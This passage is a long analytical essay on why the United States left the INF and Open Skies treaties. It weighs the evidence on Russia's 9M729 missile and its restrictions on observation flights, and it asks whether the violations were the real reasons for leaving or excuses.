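The Trump administration at first stayed in the treaty and increased the pressure on Russia. After a year-long review, it announced an "integrated" strategy on 8 December 2017, the treaty's thirtieth anniversary. It would keep negotiating, penalise companies that had worked on the Russian missile, and start research on a conventional ground-launched missile of its own. The research was legal because the treaty banned producing and flight-testing such missiles but not designing them. The administration promised to stop the penalties and the research if Russia complied. The commission met from 12 to 14 December and again settled nothing.

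This looks much like enforcement, because the penalties were limited and Russia could end them by complying. But the policy lasted only about ten months, so it is hard to know whether they would have worked. On 20 October 2018, Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's violation.

The United States did not give Russia a deadline until 4 December 2018, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and said that the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to "full and verifiable compliance". NATO's foreign ministers supported the finding. Two days later Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that Russia could get rid of the missile or the launcher, or change the system so that it no longer exceeded the permitted range, according to The Moscow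 Times' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018). The United States had to be able to verify whichever option Russia chose.

This was a weak cure period because the president had already announced that he was leaving, so Russia had little reason to believe that destroying its missiles would change his mind. In January, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said American diplomats had described the decision as final and not open to dialogue, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russia, in Effort to Defuse U.S. Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile*. Ryabkov had an interest in saying so, but the order of events makes his claim plausible. But Russia had offered nothing during the ten months when Washington was promising to lift its penalties if Russia complied.

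Talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019 failed, as did a last attempt in Beijing at the end of the month. The United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and Russia announced its own suspension the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August.

### What Russia said about the missile

Christopher Ford, an official on Trump's National Security Council, publicly named the 9M729 in a speech on 29 November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it complied with the treaty. Ryabkov gave a fuller answer on 26 November 2018. He called the 9M729 an upgraded version of a missile from the Iskander-M, a mobile short-range system. He said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it flew less than 480 km. He also said Russia had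 almost finished its reply to the latest American questions when Trump announced the exit, according to The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims*.

On 23 January 2019 the Russian army showed foreign military attachés and journalists a launcher and a container for the 9M729 missile. No American or other NATO officials came, because they regarded the event as a publicity exercise. Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, who commanded Russia's missile troops and artillery, compared the missile with the older 9M728, which Russia said could fly 490 km. He said the 9M729 was 53 cm longer because it had a bigger warhead and a new guidance system. He said it could fly only 480 km because it was heavier but had the same engine and fuel tank.

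A heavier missile with the same fuel should not fly as far, so the reasoning is sound if the 9M728 could fly no further than 490 km. But some analysts had thought the 9M728 could fly several times the 360 km it had flown in tests. Visitors could not check what was inside the longer body. In a missile 51 cm across, an extra 53 cm adds about 110 litres, and a closed container looks the same whether that space holds explosives, electronics or fuel. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also doubted that the launcher or the container had a 9M729 in it.

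Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, took the briefing more seriously than Washington did. His *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) highlights Matveyevsky's statement that all tests of surface-to-surface missiles at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed under the treaty's limit (intercontinental missiles were an obvious exception). Coats had said that the 9M729 flew well beyond that limit from the same site. Podvig looked for a way both men could be right but did not find one. Omitting naval missiles from Russia's list would not explain the conflict, because the Americans were accusing Russia of testing the 9M729 itself, not just a naval relative. Holding the long flights elsewhere would not explain it either, because Coats had placed them at the same site. One of the two governments was therefore apparently wrong, and Podvig wanted the United States to say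 explicitly which Russian statement was false, though he doubted that it would.

The United States could have published the date and distance of one of the long flights at little risk, since it had already announced that the flights took place and given Russia the coordinates. Other governments would then have had something specific to raise with Moscow. But intelligence agencies have reasons to withhold such details, because an accurate figure can help the other side work out how they obtained it.

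### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia said the United States was violating the treaty in three ways. The Pentagon's reviews found no violation, but the Pentagon had an interest in that result, so comparing each charge with the treaty's text is a better test.

The first charge, about target missiles, is the weakest of the three. To test its missile defences, the United States fired rockets such as the Hera, which used engines from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 km. Russia said that these were in effect intermediate-range missiles. But Article VII expressly allowed such rockets for research, provided that their stages did not come from the missiles the treaty had abolished and that their launchers were at declared sites.

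Russia's charge about armed drones has some basis in the treaty's text. The treaty defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift, and banned ground-launched ones that deliver weapons over the prohibited distances. Some armed drones fit that description quite well. The United States replied that drones, unlike missiles, return and can fly again. That distinction is sensible, and the negotiators in 1987 were probably not thinking of banning reusable aircraft, but the distinction is not in the definition. The Congressional Research Service adds that a remotely piloted drone may not count as "unmanned", which seems strained.

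Russia cared most about the Mk 41 launcher. American warships use it to fire interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles, whose range would put them under the treaty's ban if they were launched from land. In May 2016 the United States began operating a land-based missile defence site in Romania with Mk 41 launchers, part of a system called Aegis Ashore, and it planned another in Poland. Russia said that the launchers at these sites could fire Tomahawks at its territory. In January 2019 it told the Conference on Disarmament that American missiles already in Poland and Romania had a range of 2,500 km (UN Geneva, 2019).

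The treaty's definition favours the United States here, because a banned launcher was one for launching ground-launched cruise missiles, and the Mk 41 had never launched one. American officials also said that the version in Romania was a different launcher, without the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. But outside observers cannot see software. Other arms control agreements have required visible differences between systems with different purposes, and the INF Treaty did not. Russia therefore had to trust what the United States said a launcher could do, just as it was asking the United States to trust what it said about how far a missile could fly.

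### The Geneva offer

At Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia proposed to settle the two disputes together. According to press reports, Russia would display the 9M729 and show that the missile could not reach the banned range, and the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. Ryabkov promised "unprecedented transparency", but he described "a presentation and a briefing on the missile" in return for "practical steps" on Aegis Ashore, as Sputnik reported in *Russia Ready to Show US 'Unprecedented Transparency' Over SSC-8 Missile* (2019).

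Thompson rejected the offer. She said looking at the missile would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel", and that only its verifiable destruction would bring Russia back into compliance. Ryabkov called this demand an ultimatum in Interfax's *U.S. demand that Russia scrap 9M729 is unacceptable*. In TASS's *US demands to dig deep into Russia's missile sector inadmissible*, he also objected that verified destruction would give American specialists a very deep look into Russian missile work.

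Thompson was right that a display could not settle the matter. A cruise missile's range depends on how much fuel it carries, how fast its engine burns that fuel, how much it weighs and how high it flies. A demonstration flight would not have helped much either, because Russia could have left the tank half empty. And if the United States was right about the earlier tests, Russia could have displayed a missile specially fitted with a smaller tank and left the deployed ones unchanged.

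Washington could still have discussed the offer and asked for more. It could have asked to pick a missile at random from a deployed battalion, open it, measure the tank, and watch it fly until its fuel ran out, which is how the treaty defined range. Russia might have agreed if it had nothing to hide, and a refusal would have given other countries better evidence than five years of American statements had. In exchange, the United States would have had to show Russia some launchers that Washington said were harmless. The Congressional Research Service suggested that extra steps on the launchers might be useful politically, even if the treaty did not require them.

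Thompson's position had also hardened. In December she had said that Russia could comply by modifying the missile, which assumes that inspectors could verify a shorter range. In January she said that Russia had to destroy it. She may have concluded that no such check was practical, or that Russia would never allow one.

The best argument for refusing outright is that Russia had been stalling for years and would have used new talks to keep stalling while it fielded missiles. Coats had already reported "multiple battalions" in service. The trade would also have equated a missile that the United States considered plainly illegal with a launcher that it considered legal. Still, talks during the six-month notice period would not have delayed the exit. According to SIPRI, the Special Verification Commission did not meet in 2019.

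### What the missile did in Ukraine

In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Reuters that Russia was using the 9M729 against his country. A second senior official said Russia had fired it 23 times since 21 August and twice in 2022. A military source said one of the missiles, fired on 5 October, had flown more than 1,200 km. The Star published the Reuters report as *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty*.

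The Ukrainian government had a motive to publicise these attacks, because it wanted American Tomahawks and was trying to persuade Trump that Putin was insulting him. But some of the evidence does not depend on its word alone. Reuters saw pictures of debris from Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine. Two pieces were marked 9M729, and Lewis found the engine and other parts consistent with that missile. Lapaiivka is more than 600 km from Russian territory, so a missile fired from Russia would have exceeded the 500 km limit even by the shortest route.

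In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post carried a second Reuters report, with ten images of fragments from four regions of western Ukraine. Lewis and analysts at Janes, a British defence intelligence company, judged that the fragments probably came from the 9M729, although Reuters could not confirm where or when the photographs were taken. Ukrainian prosecutors had by then put the 1,200 km figure in a written statement, and a law enforcement source reported at least four more firings on 17 February. Russia also used the missile against Kyiv on 24 May, according to UNN's *Russia struck Kyiv on May 24 with a rare 9M729 missile*. That attack is weak evidence of the missile's range, since Russia can reach Kyiv with missiles that fly less than 500 km. Russia's Defence Ministry did not respond to Reuters in either October or February.

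Independent estimates based on the missile's design suggest that it could fly as far as it has been fired without a bigger fuel tank. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher who has worked with the dimensions Russia gave in 2019, put the range at 1,700 km or more. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies put it above 2,000 km. Both estimates appear in The War Zone's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025). A defender of the Russian position could argue that Russia enlarged the tank after the treaty ended in 2019, when it was free to do so. The firings alone cannot rule this out, but Russia would have had to multiply the range by two and a half without renaming the missile.

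It is reasonable to conclude that the 9M729 broke the treaty and that Russia's figure of 480 km was false. Nobody outside the two governments has seen proof of the long flights from the fixed launcher, but the legal case does not depend on them. A ground-launched cruise missile that could fly 1,200 km before its fuel ran out was illegal no matter how far Russia had tested it. The refusal at Geneva also looks more justified now than it did at the time, because Russia was offering to demonstrate a false range.

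William Alberque, an analyst at the Pacific Forum think tank, wrote after the first reports that experts who had tried to undercut the American claims should apologise. Those who doubted the range seem to have been wrong, though Podvig's request for a specific rebuttal was reasonable and the United States could have met it. But someone can accept everything Coats said about the missile and still think Obama was right to stay. Both administrations believed that Russia was cheating but thought the treaty worth keeping, until Trump changed course in October 2018. Whether he was right depends on what Russia would have done if the United States had stayed, which nobody can work out from the missile's range.

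## What was the American case for leaving the Open Skies Treaty?

Unlike the 9M729, Russia's restrictions on Open Skies flights were never secret. The United States first reported problems with Russia's compliance in 2004, and Russia resolved some of them, such as an altitude limit over Chechnya that it dropped in 2016. When Mike Pompeo announced the American withdrawal in May 2020, he objected that Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, closed a strip along the border with Georgia to flights, refused a flight over a military exercise, and designated a refuelling airfield in Crimea.

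### The limit over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a small, heavily militarised Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, with no land link to the rest of Russia. In April 2014 a Polish crew flew about 1,500 km over it. Russia's Foreign Ministry later said the aircraft had gone back and forth, causing problems for the region's only international airport and "serious financial costs" (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*). Russia then limited each Open Skies mission to 500 km over Kaliningrad.

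The treaty set a maximum distance for observation flights from each airfield. The maximum was 5,500 km for Kubinka, the airfield near Moscow used for flights over Kaliningrad. In its yearly compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2020) argued that no rule let a host country set a lower limit for one region, and that the members had agreed not to reduce an airfield's maximum. Russia insisted that its cap complied with the treaty. Safety concerns might have justified an objection to the Polish route, but they hardly justify a permanent cap on every flight over the region.

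The cap probably did not hide much, though. The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative American think tank, listed it among Russia's violations but accepted that it did not put any point in Kaliningrad off limits. Russia claimed that a crew could still photograph 77 to 98% of the region in one flight, while Russian crews could photograph only 2.7% of Alaska. The comparison is misleading because Alaska is more than 100 times as large, so 2.7% of it is about three times the area of Kaliningrad. But if Russia's figures for Kaliningrad are right, the cap mainly kept crews from photographing the rest of the region, or passing over the same site twice, on the same flight.

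In February 2020 Russia let American, Estonian and Lithuanian observers fly 505 km over Kaliningrad, 5 km more than the limit it had imposed. James Gilmore, the American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, called the flight "very cooperative". But Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, said Russia still treated its obligations as "guidelines or options". Davis suspects that Russia may have timed the concession to influence the debate about an American exit.

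### The border with Georgia and the airfield in Crimea

Article VI of the treaty barred flights within 10 km of the border with a non-member country. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. From May 2010 it refused flights within 10 km of its border with them.

Whether the closed strip broke the treaty depends on whether the two regions are states. If they are, Russia had to keep crews away from its border with them, because neither had joined the treaty. If they belong to Georgia, which was a member, that rule did not apply, and Russia broke the treaty by closing part of its own territory. All the other members considered the regions part of Georgia, but the treaty's commission worked by consensus, so Russia could block any ruling against it. A Western government that accepted the closed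 strip would also have been accepting Russia's claim that the regions no longer belonged to Georgia after the war.

Russia could still open the strip without giving up its legal argument, and in April 2018 it offered to do so if Georgia let Russian flights in again. Georgia had refused them since 2012 in response to the closure, and this refusal arguably broke the treaty too. The two countries reached no agreement, and in April 2019 Russia rejected a route near the border that American, Swedish and German observers had proposed. Sokov (2021) suggests in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* that the members could at worst have lived with a permanent disagreement, as they did over Turkey's restrictions on flights over Cyprus.

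Russia created a similar problem in 2014, the year it seized Crimea from Ukraine, by designating an airfield there as a refuelling stop. A crew that landed there would have been treating Crimea as Russian. Pompeo called the designation an attempt to advance Russia's claim to the peninsula, but the U.S. State Department did not list it among Russia's violations of the treaty.

### The refused flight over an exercise

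Russia's conduct during Tsentr-2019, a military exercise in September 2019, is much harder to defend. According to the U.S. State Department, American and Canadian observers arrived on 16 September with a plan to fly over the Orenburg region, where the exercise would take place. Russian officials gave them the current notices of restricted airspace, none of which affected the route, and the two sides signed the plan the next day.

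On 19 September, after the crew had flown the first part of the route, the Russians said air traffic controllers would not allow the second. Several hours later they produced a notice, apparently published on 16 September, that restricted the airspace within 150 km of Orenburg airfield. Aircraft could still fly above 27,000 feet. The observers offered to cross at 37,000 feet and to spend less time over the exercise. Russia refused again, and the observers abandoned the mission.

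Russia said it could not guarantee the aircraft's safety and that the United States had turned down another time slot. But that slot fell after the exercise had finished in the area, and outside the 96 hours the treaty allowed for a mission. Under the treaty, a host had four hours after receiving a plan to propose changes, and the changes could not prevent observation of any point, even in hazardous airspace. Observation flights also had priority over ordinary air traffic, yet under Russia's own notice an airliner could have flown the route that Russia refused to the observers.

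In March 2020 Gilmore said that Russia had promised to be less reluctant about flights over its major exercises, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020).

### Restrictions in return

The United States began retaliating well before it left the treaty. In September 2017 it limited Russian flights over Hawaii to 900 km, stopped waiving some American aviation rules for Open Skies flights, and stopped letting crews stay overnight at some refuelling airfields. It also limited flights over Alaska, where it keeps missile-defence interceptors, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Limits U.S. Military Flyovers in Tit-for-Tat Response* (2017). Russia responded that October by ending several arrangements that had made American flights easier, withdrawing overnight stays at three airfields, and promising to apply its own air traffic rules strictly. It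 also planned to let American flights use fewer airbases from 1 January 2018.

Washington described its measures as reversible and fully compliant with the treaty. If that is right, they were not countermeasures in the legal sense, because the United States was only withdrawing favours and exercising its rights. Russia disagreed, arguing that the treaty did not allow a distance limit for the refuelling airfield in Hawaii, and that a correct calculation would in any case give at least 1,160 km. It also complained that crews over Alaska's Aleutian Islands had to stay within 24 nautical miles of the coast. Shah (2020) reproduces these complaints in *ELN Live Brief on the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*. Each government therefore accused the other of inventing a distance limit, although the United States could at least cite a treaty provision on special procedures for Hawaii.

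No regular flights took place in 2018, because the members could not agree on that year's quotas while Georgia and Russia were in dispute. The United States also blocked approval of Russia's new digital cameras until late that year. Flights resumed in 2019, with the restrictions on both sides still in force.

### The case for leaving

In his statement of 21 May 2020, Pompeo said that Russia had acted "as if it were free to turn its obligations off and on at will". This is a stronger case for leaving than any one of the restrictions, because the treaty was meant to reassure its members, and a country that decides each time whether to admit observers gives them little reassurance.

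Pompeo also made a new and more alarming charge, that Russia appeared to be using Open Skies pictures to plan strikes with precision-guided conventional weapons on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. When reporters asked for details, Ford said he was "not at liberty" to give them, and conceded that such use was "not a violation per se".

Some military officials had worried about the flights for years. In 2016 Vincent Stewart, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that Russia was collecting "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and infrastructure. But Terry Benedict, the vice admiral who had run the Navy's strategic weapons programme, told a hearing the same year that the flights added only "incremental value" to what Russia learned by other means.

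The administration also argued that the treaty was obsolete. Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, said that anyone could download commercial satellite pictures "in a matter of seconds" and that these met the treaty's original purpose. Critics pointed out that this weakened the charge about planning strikes, because Russia could download the pictures too. A defender of the charge could reply that the flights were more useful to Russia, whose satellites were weaker than America's. The Congressional Research Service reports that some American officials feared better cameras would help Russia make up for this, while others noted that the cameras Russia would use were less precise than commercial satellites. Without evidence that Russia got something from the flights that it could not buy, the charge adds little to the case for leaving. An American exit also would not have stopped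 Russia from photographing American bases in Europe as long as Russia stayed in the treaty.

The charge also made it unclear what Russia could do to change the outcome. Pompeo said that the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Trump told reporters that "until they adhere, we will pull out", but also that there was a very good chance of a new agreement. But the treaty allowed Russia to photograph American infrastructure, so Russia could have complied fully and continued to do so. Asked what Russia would have to do, Ford replied, "that's a fact pattern we'll have to deal with when we encounter it", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*. In the INF dispute, by contrast, American officials had listed steps that would satisfy them. The pandemic had also halted Open Skies flights in mid-March, so until flights resumed,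 Russia could not show a change of policy by accepting one.

### Was leaving proportionate?

The U.S. State Department described eight missions that Russia had restricted in 2017 and 2019: six over Kaliningrad, one near Georgia and one over the exercise in Orenburg. The observers gave up only the Orenburg mission, and the others seem to have flown shorter or altered routes. Eight missions are about half a percent of the more than 1,500 that members had flown since 2002. That share understates the problem, because many of those flights were not over Russia, the eight cases come from only two years, and crews may have stopped proposing routes they expected Russia to refuse.

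A comparison with the American flights is fairer. Sokov cites a count of 181 American flights over Russia and Belarus since 2002, against 77 Russian flights over the United States. The age and poor maintenance of the American aircraft may have prevented more American flights than Russia did. James Mattis, then the defence secretary, told a senator in May 2018 that the United States had completed only 64% of its scheduled flights over Russia the year before, and complained about its outdated aircraft. The State Department had formally called Russia's restrictions violations for the first time a month earlier, but Mattis still thought the treaty was in America's "best interests".

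The closed strip was also very small. Even if it had covered the whole Russian-Georgian border, which is about 900 km long, it would have been roughly 0.05% of Russia. But the amount of territory is a poor measure of what observers lost, because a government worried about another attack on Georgia would particularly want to see that strip, and one worried about a surprise attack would want to see a large exercise while it was happening.

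It is therefore unclear whether the restrictions defeated the treaty's purpose. Anderson and Vaddi (2020), in *When Can the President Withdraw From the Open Skies Treaty?*, report that experts doubted the restrictions amounted to a material breach, and that no member had claimed one. The refusal over Orenburg comes closest, especially since the United States had complained about similar refusals since 2013. Routinely closing Russian exercises to observers would have denied them much of what the treaty was meant to provide. But Russia had said it would change this practice, and the United States left before it could find out whether Russia would.

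By leaving, the United States gave up all its flights over Russia because Russia had restricted some of them. This was a small loss for a country with good satellites, but satellites were hardly a new reason to leave. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee already expected in 1993 that the treaty would be of only "marginal direct benefit" to the United States, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020).

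The flights could still do some things that satellites could not easily do. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos that the flights had photographed Russian railway lines that were hard to capture in a single satellite pass, and had helped inspectors preview sites covered by nuclear treaties. Clouds and fixed orbits also limit what satellites can see. The biggest difference was that a government could share pictures from a flight without revealing what its spy satellites could do. Members flew over Russia 22 times in the first phase of the war in Ukraine, according to *Turbulence in arms control*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA.

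The Pentagon said it would look for ways to give allies more imagery. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, warned that declassifying images takes time and that critics would dismiss commercial ones as doctored. The Baltic states and several other members had no observation aircraft of their own, so the American withdrawal also penalized countries that had complied.

The treaty game suggests that a fairly small penalty can deter a violation that everyone sees at once. The United States was already using small penalties, and an advocate of leaving could fairly say that Russia had kept its restrictions anyway. But the United States had not tried every step short of leaving. It could have continued its own flights while tightening the limits on Russian flights over Alaska and Hawaii, or asked the other members to suspend the treaty with Russia.

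### Was it an ultimatum?

Sokov, a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Nonproliferation, thinks Washington never seriously negotiated. He sums up its approach as "admit violations and fix them the way we say they should be fixed." He traces this to Barack Obama's administration, which he says insisted on its own reading of the treaty and would not accept any Russian complaint as valid. The American compliance reports kept finding no American violations. Sokov thinks a little cooperation could have settled most of the disputes, and he sees the longer flight over Kaliningrad and the offer on the Georgian border as signs that Russia was willing. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, made the same complaint about the American approach in May 2020 and compared the American demands to those in the INF dispute.

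American officials could answer that they had repeatedly raised the restrictions with Russia, worked with allies on a joint response since 2015, and tried reversible penalties before leaving. They could also say there was little to negotiate, because the treaty already gave them the right to observe any point in Russia. If Russia could win concessions by closing off a region, it would have a reason to close off more.

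This answer works well for the exercise, where Russia only had to honour a plan it had signed, but less well for Kaliningrad. The United States had imposed the limit over Hawaii to get Russia to comply and had called it reversible, so when Russia allowed a 505 km flight over Kaliningrad in February 2020, Washington could have offered to relax its limit as Russia relaxed its own. Instead it gave notice of withdrawal three months later. But Sokov overstates how hard it would have been for Russia to meet the American demand on the Georgian border. Russia's 2018 offer showed that it could admit flights there and still call Abkhazia and South Ossetia independent. He also acknowledges that Russia's concession on Kaliningrad came late, after reports in autumn 2019 that the White House had already decided to leave.

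### The notice that Congress required

Congress had tried to slow down an exit. The defence act that Trump signed on 20 December 2019 required the secretaries of state and defence to notify Congress at least 120 days before they told the other members that the United States was leaving. They had to confirm that leaving was in the interest of national security and that they had consulted the other members. Together with the treaty's six-month notice period, this meant that leaving would take about ten months.

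Pompeo and Mark Esper, the defence secretary, notified Congress on 22 May 2020, the same day the United States gave notice under the treaty. They confirmed both points but said waiting another 120 days would be contrary to national security.

| | Congress receives notice | Treaty members receive notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the administration did | 22 May 2020 | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 |
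| With the 120-day wait | 22 May 2020 | 19 September 2020 | 19 March 2021 |

The next presidential term began on 20 January 2021. If the administration had waited, whoever won the November election could have revoked the notice before it took effect.

The Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch, had advised that the waiting period was unconstitutional. In its view only the president can exercise the country's right to leave a treaty, and Congress cannot make him wait. It added that he should still respect the waiting period, out of courtesy to Congress, as far as his diplomatic aims allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) notes that no court has gone so far as to say that Congress has no power over treaty exits. Leading House Democrats accused the administration of breaking the law, and some Republicans also objected.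 Anderson and Vaddi had predicted that courts would probably avoid the question, because the act required notice without expressly forbidding the president to leave before giving it. (Congress was more explicit in 2023, when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without its approval or the Senate's.)

Leaving quickly can be defended if the aim was to punish Russia, because a violator has less reason to fear a penalty it expects the next president to cancel. But a government that wanted Russia to comply should have welcomed four more months, which would have given Russia more time to fix its violations and perhaps allowed some flights to test its promises. Russia had already restricted flights over Kaliningrad for six years and near Georgia for ten, so waiting would probably have done little harm.

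The administration could also have obeyed Congress and still left before the inauguration by sending the notification by 22 March 2020. There were signs by the previous autumn that it was considering an exit. Instead, Esper and Pompeo reportedly agreed to start the process in early April, without the usual review through the National Security Council. Sokov doubts that Trump was thinking about the deadline, since Trump expected to win the election, but suspects that some officials and congressional leaders wanted to make the exit hard to reverse. Whatever the motive, the administration skipped a step that would have made the penalty look more carefully considered and the offer to reconsider look more sincere.

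The withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, 59 days before Joe Biden became president. Pompeo wrote that day that America was "more secure because of it, as Russia remains in noncompliance with its obligations" (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*, 2020). Russia said it was keeping all its options open. Biden had criticised the decision as a candidate, but his administration later chose not to rejoin.

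## Were the violations the reason for leaving or an excuse?

Russia's missile broke the INF Treaty, and its refusal of the flight near Orenburg is very hard to reconcile with Open Skies. But a real violation can still be an excuse, since a state that wants to leave a treaty would rather cite a real violation than invent one. An outsider therefore can't tell from the exit alone whether a state left because of the violation or used it as an excuse.

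### What an exit does to an observer's beliefs

Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to be an enforcer or an opportunist, and the state's partner then cheats. An enforcer leaves with a chance of 0.6, since it may prefer a milder penalty or lose its nerve for the reasons Iklé gave. An opportunist has been waiting for an excuse and leaves with a chance of 0.9. If the state leaves, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

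P(enforcer, given that it left) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = **0.40**.

So leaving lowers the observer's belief that the state is a sincere enforcer from 50% to 40%, while staying raises it to 80%. The numbers are invented, but leaving lowers that belief whenever an opportunist is more likely to leave than a sincere enforcer. A sincere enforcer therefore looks somewhat less sincere if it carries out its threat and more sincere if it doesn't.

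Now suppose that leaving would hurt the leaver. The enforcer accepts the loss and still has a 0.6 chance of leaving, but the opportunist's chance is now only 0.1. The probability that a party that left is the enforcer becomes 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%.

Starting beliefs matter too, so two governments can reason correctly from the same exit and still disagree. After the first kind of exit, the painless one, an ally that began at 80% ends at about 73%, and a rival that began at 20% ends at about 14%.

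To learn more, an observer has to look for conduct that is likelier from one kind of state than from the other. The definitions of enforcement and opportunism suggest five tests:

1. **Was the finding made before the wish to leave?** An enforcer wants to leave because of the violation. An opportunist wants to leave because of the treaty's limits, and may have wanted to for years.
2. **Did the leaver offer a cure that the violator could reach?** An enforcer would be glad if the violator complied. For an opportunist that would be a setback, because it would lose its excuse.
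3. **Did the penalty cost the leaver anything?** This is the difference between 40% and 86% in the example.
4. **Was the penalty proportionate?** An enforcer has no reason to destroy more of the treaty than deterrence requires.
5. **Does the state stay in treaties that others keep?** Here there is no violation to hide behind.

The tests overlap because a state that dislikes a treaty's limits will probably have wanted to leave early and will lose little by going. An observer who treats these as separate evidence is partly counting the same fact twice. An opportunist can also easily pass the second test by offering a cure it expects the violator to refuse.

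### Bolton's article and Obama's finding

The finding that Russia had violated the INF Treaty came from a government that wanted to keep the treaty. Barack Obama's administration complained to Russia from 2013 and went public in 2014, although the accusation was awkward for its own arms control policy. The allies' agreement carries weight for a similar reason. Christopher Ford, who handled the issue in Trump's first administration, recalls in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026) how hard it was to get Britain, France and Germany to admit that there was a violation. He thinks they feared that agreeing would end the treaty. They eventually agreed, but SWP, a German foreign policy institute, noted in 2018 that the allies' expressions of solidarity did not suggest that they had significant findings of their own.

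But some of the people who later decided to leave had wanted to do so for other reasons. John Bolton and Paula DeSutter had both worked on arms control in George W. Bush's State Department. In August 2011, almost three years before the public finding, they wrote in *A Cold War Missile Treaty That's Doing Us Harm* that the INF Treaty should be "changed or thrown out". They called it one of the few arms control agreements that governments had effectively verified and enforced, and said that earlier problems with Soviet compliance had ended satisfactorily. They objected to the treaty because it restricted Washington and Moscow while China, Iran and North Korea built missiles freely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours arms control, replied two days later and also took their case to be about those countries' missiles.

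Bolton became Trump's national security adviser in April 2018, and Trump announced the exit that October. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty*, the decision seemed to come together quickly and showed Bolton's influence. *US Announces Pullout From Key Arms Treaty With Russia* (Riechmann, Burns and Lee, 2019) quotes the association's Kingston Reif, who thought Bolton "unlikely to miss the opportunity to kill an agreement he has long despised."

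In Ford's account, by contrast, the administration first authorised research on American missiles, then left when Russia did not change course. He calls the delay of more than ten years after the first illegal flight test "disgracefully long". Ten months of Russian refusals are a good reason to move to a harsher penalty, but Bolton arrived during those same ten months, so the timing fits both explanations.

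The early finding rules out the possibility that the Trump administration made up the charge to justify a decision it had already made, but it does not show that the charge motivated Bolton.

The order of events also gives mixed evidence for Open Skies. American complaints about Russian restrictions began long before anyone seriously proposed leaving. But military officials were already objecting to lawful Russian flights two years before the State Department formally called the restrictions violations. When Republican senators Ted Cruz and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution in October 2019 calling for an exit, they cited the treaty's small intelligence value as well as Russia's violations.

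### China

The United States gave up almost nothing in Asia when it signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Anderson and Nelson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, explain that Washington had built its intermediate-range missiles to reassure European allies and had never seriously considered basing them elsewhere. Only eight countries could then make missiles with ranges above 300 km by themselves or with limited foreign help. As more countries built them, first Moscow and then Washington began to doubt that the treaty was worth keeping. Anderson and Nelson think the Russian violation set off the crisis, but that the spread of missiles was the underlying cause. By 2018 China had about 1,600 land-based short- and medium-range missiles, and SWP estimated that about 90% of them had ranges the treaty would have banned.

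Trump mentioned China from the beginning. In *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters in Elko, Nevada*, Trump (2018) first gave the Russian violation as his reason for leaving. When a reporter asked whether he meant to develop the banned missiles, he said he would have to, "unless Russia comes to us, and China comes to us" and they all agreed not to. Russia could not have met that condition on its own. Two days later, in *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters Prior to Departure for Houston, Texas*, Trump (2018) called the coming build-up a threat that "includes China" and said that China should have been in the treaty. Yet in the same exchange he said of Russia, "I'm terminating the agreement because they violated the agreement."

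Bolton also gave both reasons. In Moscow that week, he said Russian violations had caused Trump to act, then complained that the treaty left China and Iran free to build missiles (The Washington Times, 2018).

SWP suspected that China was another excuse for leaving the INF Treaty, not the real reason. A three-way ban would have required China to give up nearly all its long-range conventional firepower in the region, while the United States had no such missiles there to give up. The administration must have known that China would refuse, so SWP thought the administration's vague references to China were only meant to justify leaving. The Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Counterproductive Decision to “Terminate” the INF Treaty* emphasized that Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking American officer, had said the United States did not need new ground-based missiles to counter China.

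SWP's inference is weaker than it looks. An offer that China was sure to reject is evidence that Washington did not expect a new treaty, but a government that wanted missiles to use against China would have made the same offer. Trump and Bolton may still have believed the military case, even though Selva's view shows that it was disputed.

### Could Russia have stopped the exits?

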